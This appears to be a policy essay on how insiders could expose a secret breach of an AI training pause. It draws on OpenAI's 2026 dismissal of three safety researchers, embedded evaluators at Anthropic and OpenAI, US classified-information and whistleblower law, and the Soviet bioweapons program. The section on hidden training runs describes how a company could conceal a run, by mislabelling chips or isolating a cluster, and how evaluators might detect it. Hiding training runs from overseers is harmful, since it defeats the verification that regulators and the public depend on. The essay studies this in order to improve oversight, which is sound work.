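### What each side says

Both sides agree that the dismissals followed an investigation and that some of the researchers used Signal, but they disagree about nearly everything that would show whether the dismissals were fair.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
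| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and using disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | As for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

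On 9 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They also said the article had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

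OpenAI replied within hours that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to NDTV, it said its inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It did not describe the breach. In a staff memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

OpenAI does not seem to have publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, or accused any of them of being The Information's source. It may have good reasons for saying so little. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and is critical of OpenAI, accepts that legal and ethical duties can stop an employer from explaining a dismissal. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies, because authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms around the same time, according to Free Press Journal's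 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). But OpenAI's vague explanation gives remaining employees little idea which rule to avoid breaking.

Some of them may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, whereas the three researchers dismissed in 2026 say they never received a written explanation.

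No public finding has settled the dispute since October. Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers, but no reply from the company seems to be public. The three researchers do not seem to have sued. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

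### Whether the law protected them

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law probably didn't protect the researchers, at least for what they told outsiders. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock had not decided whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because he did not know what they had shared.

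The researchers say that contact with outsiders was part of their jobs and that they followed the rules, a defense that doesn't depend on whistleblower law. If they are right, OpenAI made a serious mistake, but a mistake alone doesn't usually make it illegal to dismiss an at-will employee.

They might have a better legal claim based on what they said inside the company. All three say they raised concerns internally about designs that would make AI harder to understand or control, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. As safety staff, they were probably covered employees under SB 53. If one of these warnings was a protected report and contributed to their dismissal, they could sue for retaliation. However, a general warning about future designs might not be specific enough to qualify.

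Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who work with whistleblowers or have worked inside a leading AI company, argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under voluntary rules a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They note that in September Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. They also list several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI disclosed only after outsiders had found them. If a company controls what outsiders learn, they see little reason to trust its account of why it dismissed people who talked to outsiders.

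This argument does not refute Bullock's reading of the law. The argument is correct that outsiders found problems OpenAI had not disclosed, but they did so without employees leaking secrets. Bullock's objection is strong if every employee may report to any private group, because some groups will have poor security or ties to competitors. It is much weaker if the law names a few organizations and binds them to secrecy. Congress could protect reports to those organizations without protecting every message to a friend at a nonprofit.

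### Who would understand a report

Suppose companies had adopted Balesni's agreement and an engineer discovered a team secretly building a forbidden design. The engineer could lawfully go to the California Attorney General if the company had lied about the design in a way that broke state law. The Attorney General's staff would have to judge whether the design made the model's written notes less reliable. Greenblatt could probably help them, but the engineer might be dismissed for going directly to him.

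Even specialists need time and access to investigate an AI company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. A government office without technical staff would do worse. A state could reduce the problem by hiring outside specialists under confidentiality agreements, so that an employee who reported to the Attorney General would reach someone able to understand the evidence.

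An inquiry into one leak can also discourage uninvolved employees from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff seems to be public, so the size of the effect is unknown.

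But even a small effect could matter during a short breach. Suppose forty people know about the three-month hidden run, and each has a 5% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it before it ends is about 40%. If fear halves each person's leak rate, the chance falls to about 22%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a dismissal over an unrelated matter could help a company hide a breach.

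Searching phones adds a more direct risk, because security staff looking for a journalist's source might find an employee's lawful messages to a regulator. California generally bars employers from demanding access to workers' personal messages but allows requests reasonably relevant to a misconduct investigation. The employer may use the messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because a manager who learned that an employee was talking to the Attorney General could find another reason to dismiss them.

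### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators might solve part of this problem, because they understand the technical work and the company has agreed to let them in. Until recently, outside evaluators had little independence. METR (2026) noted that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

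On 15 October, two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Other evaluators get less access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

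METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. However, bank inspectors can legally demand records, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

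OpenAI began more cautiously. In October it described a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as longer-term assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week stay.

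| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, records and systems, which differ for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information, except on model architectures and some other subjects | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff whom OpenAI has not pre-approved |
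| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

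The criticism is fair if the standard is Altman's own promise. But thezvi also welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and its assessors are credible. It gives outsiders much better access than they had in June.

### Could they find a hidden run?

OpenAI's assessors could probably discover covert AI development only by accident. For example, METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it has no general right to look for other runs. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI described the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

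METR has a better chance of finding a hidden run at Anthropic, where it has broader access and can talk to more people. But access similar to the risk assessment teams' would not help much if managers had hidden the run from those teams. METR's six people would also have to notice one mislabeled project among thousands, and the company could run it on an isolated group of machines.

To search for a hidden training run, evaluators would need a complete record of how the company uses its chips. Suppose a company with 500,000 chips records 25,000 of them as serving a customer-service product when they are training a new model. The run uses only 5% of the chips, so total use would reveal little. Evaluators could instead compare the number of customer requests with the number of chips assigned to the product. If the requests needed 10,000 chips and the company had assigned 35,000, they could ask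 what the other 25,000 were doing. They would also need to check the list of machines against purchases and power bills, in case the company had left out a whole data center.

Excluding model architectures would hardly affect this check, because evaluators can count chips without knowing a model's design. It would matter much more for an agreement like Balesni's, which restricts the design. METR could test whether a model's written notes matched its behavior, but it could not easily tell whether a poor result came from a forbidden design or from ordinary training. Companies also have reason to protect their designs, since one remark from an evaluator could give a competitor a valuable idea. An agreement about designs would therefore need another check, such as a government inspector with a security clearance.

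Evaluators may be more useful as people insiders can approach than as investigators. An Anthropic engineer who saw 25,000 chips running under the wrong name could ask a METR researcher down the hall about it, and the company has already told staff to share such information. METR could then ask to see the logs, and it could publish its findings without permission unless the logs fell into one of Anthropic's protected categories. Managers might try to make the project's paperwork privileged by sending it through their lawyers, but privilege covers requests for legal advice, not the fact that the machines are running.

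The engineer would still depend on the company's permission, because California law probably would not protect a report made only to METR. An engineer who wants legal protection should also report to the Attorney General, preferably before talking to METR. At OpenAI, an engineer without pre-approval could not talk substantively with Apollo unless OpenAI knew about it, and that knowledge could expose the engineer to the managers who had ordered the run.

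## Edward Snowden and American law on classified programs

In a classified government program, telling an unauthorized outsider about a hidden training run is usually a crime, not just grounds for dismissal or a lawsuit. The best-documented example of an insider in that position is Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In June 2013 he revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans. Courts later ruled this unlawful. His case resembles that of an insider in a state that secretly breaks an AI pause, because the program was unlawful and the president had approved it.

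### Who knew about the phone records

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect certain communications inside the United States without court orders. The program covered the contents of some international calls and emails, as well as bulk phone records showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Phone companies began sending records as early as November.

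Thousands of people were cleared for the secret program. A classified draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which Snowden later leaked, puts the number at more than 190 within 30 days, over 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. Of these, 1,936 worked at the NSA, 467 at the FBI, 460 at the CIA and 60 in Congress. Fourteen belonged to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence wiretaps in secret. The program's own security officer supplied the clearance figures, according to the inspector general's final review.

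Many of these people knew only part of the program. Until 2005, people with one level of clearance knew only that it existed, and those with a second level could see whom it targeted. The president's authorization stayed in a safe in the NSA director's office, and most operational staff could not read it. Some of them unknowingly broke its terms because the vice president's lawyer had refused to show them those terms. The same lawyer refused to let the NSA's lawyers and its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, read the Justice Department's original opinion that the program was legal. The inspector general, Joel Brenner, recalls in *Reflections on the Ig's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* that he did not hear of the program until four months after he took office in April 2002.

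A later episode shows how hard it can be for insiders to recognize a breach. In 2009 the government admitted to the secret court that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard for a search. The NSA's director explained that "no single person" had "a complete technical understanding" of the system, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs.

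Outsiders also knew, because the NSA had approached seven private companies, which the draft report calls A to G. Three cooperated fully, and at least two decided not to take part. None of the seven seems to have told the public at the time.

### How long the secret held

| Date | What the public learned | Time since the program began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2005 | The New York Times reported that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without warrants | 4 years, 2 months |
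| 11 May 2006 | USA Today reported, from unnamed sources, that phone companies were giving the NSA the records of tens of millions of Americans | 4 years, 7 months |
| 5 June 2013 | The Guardian published a secret court order that Snowden had supplied | 11 years, 8 months |

The collection of phone records therefore stayed secret for 4 years and 7 months if an unconfirmed newspaper report counts as exposure, and for 11 years and 8 months if only proof does. The second figure is the better guide for an AI pause. After the USA Today report, two of the three companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their role. The government confirmed nothing, and the collection went on in secret for another seven years. Snowden's document was much harder to deny because it was an order signed by a judge, and the government soon acknowledged the program. An AI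 program that stayed secret for 11 years and 8 months could complete 46 three-month training runs, one after another.

The partial leaks changed how the government justified the program but did not interrupt the NSA's collection. The 2005 story made the phone companies nervous, and one of them wanted a court order compelling it to hand over records. On 24 May 2006 the secret court signed such an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Congress had renewed that section two months earlier, after a public debate in which nobody mentioned the phone records.

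### The charges and the rulings

Prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Snowden on 14 June 2013, nine days after the first story, and unsealed it a week later. It accuses him of two violations of the Espionage Act and of stealing government property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors file Espionage Act charges against Edward Snowden*. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, so he faced up to 30 years on the original charges. Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow that month and became a Russian citizen in 2022. No president seems to have pardoned him.

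In January 2014, after Snowden's disclosures had opened the program to outside review, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for it. The board reasoned that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the section did not authorize the NSA to collect anything. Two of the five members dissented from this legal conclusion. The board also could identify no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It found no evidence of bad faith by the officials who ran the program.

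In May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It called the government's reading of the law "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). Congress ended bulk collection the next month. In 2020 a second appeals court also found the program unlawful.

Neither ruling gives Snowden a defense, because the Espionage Act does not ask whether the secret was lawful.

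### What the law forbids

The president sets the rules for classified information by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may mark information "top secret" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The order forbids them to classify anything to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. People with security clearances who believe information is improperly classified may challenge its classification inside the government, and the order bars retaliation against them.

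But the ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking does not let anyone publish that information. In a 1979 spying case, an appeals court held that a defendant charged with disclosing communications intelligence could not argue that the government should never have classified it. An engineer who believes a program is classified only to hide a breach can tell an internal panel but not a newspaper.

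Everyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. People who entered the phone records program signed another covering especially sensitive intelligence. These agreements must now state that they do not override whistleblower laws.

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, and prosecutors use it against people who talk to reporters as well as against spies. The main provision, section 793, makes it a crime to willfully give information relating to the national defense to someone not entitled to receive it. If the information is not in a document, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Courts have generally not required this for documents. An insider who hands over a training log is therefore easier to convict than one who only describes it, although the log is far more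 convincing to a journalist.

The Espionage Act has no public-interest defense. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had done it. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a British military magazine, and rejected his argument that the act covered only espionage. A judge can still give a shorter sentence because of a good motive.

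Critics of the Espionage Act want Congress to let defendants argue that the public benefit of a disclosure outweighed its harm. The act's defenders reply that a single employee cannot judge the harm, because compartmentalization hides most of the information needed to do so. This is a fair objection to leaving the decision to the employee, but a weaker one to letting a jury decide afterwards, once it has seen the government's evidence.

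Former intelligence staff who want to write about their work must normally submit the text to the government first, a process called prepublication review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from it.

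Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence in a civil lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognized this privilege in 1953, when the Air Force refused to hand over its report on a fatal bomber crash. The report became public decades later, and it mostly described poor maintenance rather than secret equipment. The privilege can also defeat an employee's own claim. In 2005 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a CIA officer's racial discrimination suit because he could not have proved it without secret evidence.

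Secrecy also used to stop people from suing over surveillance, since they could not show that the NSA had collected their data. The Supreme Court threw out one such challenge in February 2013. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, recounts that it sued over the phone records on 11 June, six days after the Guardian story. This time it had a published order addressed to its own phone company. That suit led to the 2015 ruling, which probably could not have happened without the leak.

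### The lawful route

A cleared insider may report wrongdoing to people who are also cleared to hear it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the steps for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies:

1. The insider reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The term covers a serious violation of law or a flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy.
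2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
4. If the agency does not send it, or the inspector general finds it not credible, the insider may go to the committees directly, after notifying the agency and following its instructions on how to do so securely.

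In principle, Congress would learn of a hidden training run within 21 days, but the procedure nearly failed in its most famous use. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, which led to its release to Congress about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

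Despite its name, the 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, signed in October 2012, barred intelligence agencies from punishing employees for using these channels, including by revoking their clearances. Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' employees in January 2018.

| | NSA employee in 2013 | NSA contractor in 2013 | NSA contractor since 2018 |
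|---|---|---|---|
| Could report to an inspector general and then to Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected from dismissal for reporting | Yes, by presidential directive | Not clearly | Yes, by statute |
| Could take a retaliation claim under these rules to court | No | No | No |

The last row shows the main weakness. Inspectors general review complaints of retaliation, and the president enforces the statute. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts have generally refused to review the reasons for revoking a clearance, and an engineer who loses a clearance loses the work that requires it. Inspectors general also depend on the president, and Brenner warns in an article heading that "you're not independent if you can't afford to quit". Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

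### Thomas Drake's experience

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, reported his concerns through lawful channels. From late 2001 he told his superiors that the agency was spying on Americans illegally and wasting money on Trailblazer, a data-analysis program that cost more than $1 billion before the NSA abandoned it. He also spoke to congressional investigators and gave evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose classified 2004 report largely supported the complaints about waste.

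Little changed, and Drake later contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He says he shared only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in November 2007. In 2010 a grand jury charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping documents at home, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The following year, just before trial, prosecutors dropped those charges and Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service. By then he had lost his career and most of his savings, and he was working in an Apple store.

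The government never charged Drake for going to the inspector general, though his defenders sometimes blur this. The FBI came to him through an investigation into leaks to the press. But John Crane, a former official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues gave the Justice Department information that helped it identify the people who had complained. If he is right, going to the inspector general made Drake easier to find.

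### Whether Snowden should have used it

Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to journalists. His critics reply that he never seriously tried anything else. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence that he took his concerns about surveillance to any oversight official. It also said that the law at the time protected him, although the 2012 directive did not clearly cover contractors. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten colleagues and superiors. The NSA released one email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute, but this was hardly a complaint.

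The committee's stronger criticism is that Snowden copied, by its estimate, 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. If a reporting system protected every disclosure of that kind, the government could keep very little secret.

However, the lawful route would probably not have exposed the collection of phone records, because the officials it led to already knew. The secret court had renewed its order about every 90 days since 2006, and the intelligence committees had received briefings. Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected strongly. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he did not describe the interpretation. In a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether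 the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but did not say so publicly.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to put much of the Pentagon Papers on the public record. Senators Wyden and Udall could have done the same, at the risk of losing their committee seats and their colleagues' trust. The lawful route works best when an agency has hidden something from its overseers, and poorly when the overseers have approved the secret. A government that deliberately broke an AI pause would probably have made sure that a few overseers approved it.

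### Sentences in other cases

| Person | Disclosure | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | About 700,000 documents, to WikiLeaks | 35 years; President Obama commuted it, and she served about seven |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Classified reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects, on the chat platform Discord | 15 years |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian election hacking, to a news site | 5 years, 3 months |
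| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and contractor | Documents on drone strikes, to a reporter | 3 years, 9 months |
| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Two documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran, which spread on social media | 3 years, 1 month |
| Kevin Luke, retired Army colonel | A photo of a classified email, to a woman he met online | 2 years |
| Thomas Drake, NSA official | Pleaded guilty to misusing a computer | 1 year's probation |

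Hale's sentence is in the middle of the seven listed, though these well-known cases are not a representative sample. The maximum penalties are much higher than the sentences imposed. *United States of America v. Daniel Everette Hale* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, lists five counts, including obtaining documents, passing them on and stealing government property, each punishable by up to ten years. Defendants who face up to 50 years have a strong reason to plead guilty, as Hale did, so juries rarely hear these cases.

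Motive seems to affect sentences less than one might expect. Winner wanted the public to know about an attack on an election, but she received more than twice the sentence of Luke, who shared war plans with an online date, according to The Daily Beast's *Retired Colonel Sentenced for Sending Online Date Secret War Plans*.

The government also finds leakers quickly when it can see who opened a document. Rahman printed the two documents he leaked on 17 October 2024, and the FBI arrested him on 12 November, according to TRT World's *Ex-CIA analyst who leaked Israel's plan to strike Iran gets three years*. Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases. In January 2026 a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, for allegedly passing classified reports to a journalist who used them in at least five articles. Investigators found messages between the two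 on Perez-Lugones's phone, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. In October the FBI arrested another contractor, Ian Brinksman, over alleged leaks that appeared in an online publication, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). He allegedly opened reports outside his work duties, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Neither case seems to have reached a verdict.

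### An engineer in a classified AI program

Suppose the United States joins an international pause that forbids training runs above 10^26 operations. A year later, an intelligence agency secretly starts such a run on an isolated cluster, and a contractor's engineer who maintains the chips realizes what it is. An AI company's staff could be in the same position if cleared for government work. An executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), so some evidence about advanced models may already be secret.

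The engineer's protection would depend first on whether the run breaks American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that some treaties do not bind American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. If Congress had written the pause into a statute, the run would violate federal law, and the engineer could clearly report it as an urgent concern. If the pause were only a political commitment between presidents, the agency could call the complaint a difference of opinion about policy. Government lawyers might also have written a secret opinion that the run falls under a national-security exception, and the engineer might not be allowed to read it, just as the NSA's lawyers were not allowed to read such an opinion in 2003.

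| Recipient | Lawful to tell? | What they could do | Risk to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superior cleared for the program | Yes | Stop the run, unless they ordered it | Illegal retaliation, with no access to court |
| An inspector general | Yes | Investigate and alert Congress | The same |
| The intelligence committees | Yes, by the steps in the 1998 act | Question officials or cut off funding | The same |
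| A journalist | No | Tell the world, including the other parties to the pause | Up to ten years in prison per charge |
| Another state in the pause | No | Demand an inspection, or resume its own training | Up to life in prison, and in some cases death |

The legal recipients of the engineer's report could stop the run but are unlikely to tell the other parties to the pause about it. Congress might even prefer to keep the program going in secret if it feared that a rival was cheating too. The engineer would have somewhat better protection in a Pentagon program outside the intelligence agencies, because a separate law lets employees of ordinary defense contractors sue over retaliation. But for its most sensitive programs, the Pentagon may brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees, so the engineer might have only a handful of people to report to.

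Telling another state is the most direct way to expose the breach and by far the most dangerous. Nathan Laatsch, a civilian employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was unhappy with the Trump administration, according to *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In March 2025 he wrote to what he thought was the email account of a friendly foreign government, reportedly Germany's, and offered it secrets. An FBI agent answered instead and arranged for him to leave a thumb drive in a park. Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026 and agreed to recommend a sentence of at least 11 years, while prosecutors agreed to ask for no more than 18, according to *Former US Defense Staffer Pleads Guilty to Leaking Intelligence to American Ally* (Jewish News Syndicate, 2026). Even the lower figure is more than twice the sentence Winner received for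 leaking to the press, although Laatsch offered the secrets to an ally and the FBI intercepted them.

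## Insiders who exposed secret weapons programs

An engineer who told another state about a secret training run would be following the example of several weapons scientists. No binding AI pause between states has existed, so their cases are the closest available evidence on how a secret breach of one might be exposed. The Soviet Union and Iraq were both violating formal international obligations when insiders exposed them. Two other insiders exposed programs that no treaty in force prohibited. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, invented his story, which the United States used to help justify a war.

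### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 without an inspection system. Britain's original draft had included one, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to 2013 slides for the University of Maryland by Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet program.

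The Soviet government decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new germ-weapons program based on genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The whole program became the largest of its kind in the world, according to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

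Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, estimated that about 70,000 people worked in the whole program. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, and roughly 15,000 worked at military institutes, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. But in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees. These estimates are rough, and all of them come from Alibek.

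Far fewer people officially knew what the work was for. Each institute had up to three explanations for what it did, which the University of Maryland slides describe:

- **The open story** was that the institute did civilian work. About 15% of the work really was civilian, which made this easier to believe.
- **The closed story** was that it was secretly developing defenses against an enemy's germ weapons.
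- **The truth** was for staff with a special "F clearance". At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had one.

If the same proportion held across Biopreparat's 40,000 employees, fewer than 300 would have known officially. Others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a leading Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand the purpose of the work. But *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) concludes that most of the scientists and technicians did not know its purpose. Both could be right about different people. A scientist who was making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics would have had strong reasons to be suspicious, while a technician who cleaned the fermentation tanks could easily have believed they were for vaccines.

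Staff also had to know about the treaty to recognize a breach. The newspaper *Pravda* announced that the treaty had taken effect but left out the articles that stated the ban. Scientists at the military institutes learned of the convention, but their superiors told them that the United States was violating it. Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the convention, though the KGB, the Soviet security service, made the same claim to them about the Americans without evidence. Alibek later wrote that he stopped believing it when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. He defected the following autumn. An insider who thinks the other side is cheating has less reason to expose his own side, so visible compliance by one party to an AI pause might make insiders elsewhere more willing to talk.

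Foreign governments had suspected the Soviet Union of secretly developing biological weapons for years. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. American analysts reexamined satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and the dispute continued for more than a decade.

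In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to the British embassy in Paris during a trip to France and asked for asylum. Britain flew him to a safe house, where intelligence officers questioned him at length. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the agreement for seventeen and a half years since signing it, or fourteen and a half years since it took effect. One defector in that time, from a workforce of tens of thousands, implies a very low leak rate. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but most other accounts, including his own earlier one, are consistent with October.)

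### What Britain and the United States did with the report

Pasechnik's information led to a private protest rather than a public accusation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the response from internal Soviet documents. Britain shared the information with the United States, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December. The British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered the protest on 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection.

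The Soviet government lied in reply. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the program, so officials were misleading their own president too. Alibek brought a draft reply to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". On 1 August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

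British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, more than fourteen months after Pasechnik defected. Staff had cleaned the production tanks and stripped some of the laboratories. The visits made the experts more suspicious but gave them no proof.

Western governments had reason to be cautious because they were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and cuts in nuclear weapons, and they did not want to weaken him against his own hardliners. A state that learned of a secret AI training run might be cautious for similar reasons, particularly if it wanted something else from the cheating government. It might also keep quiet to protect its informant.

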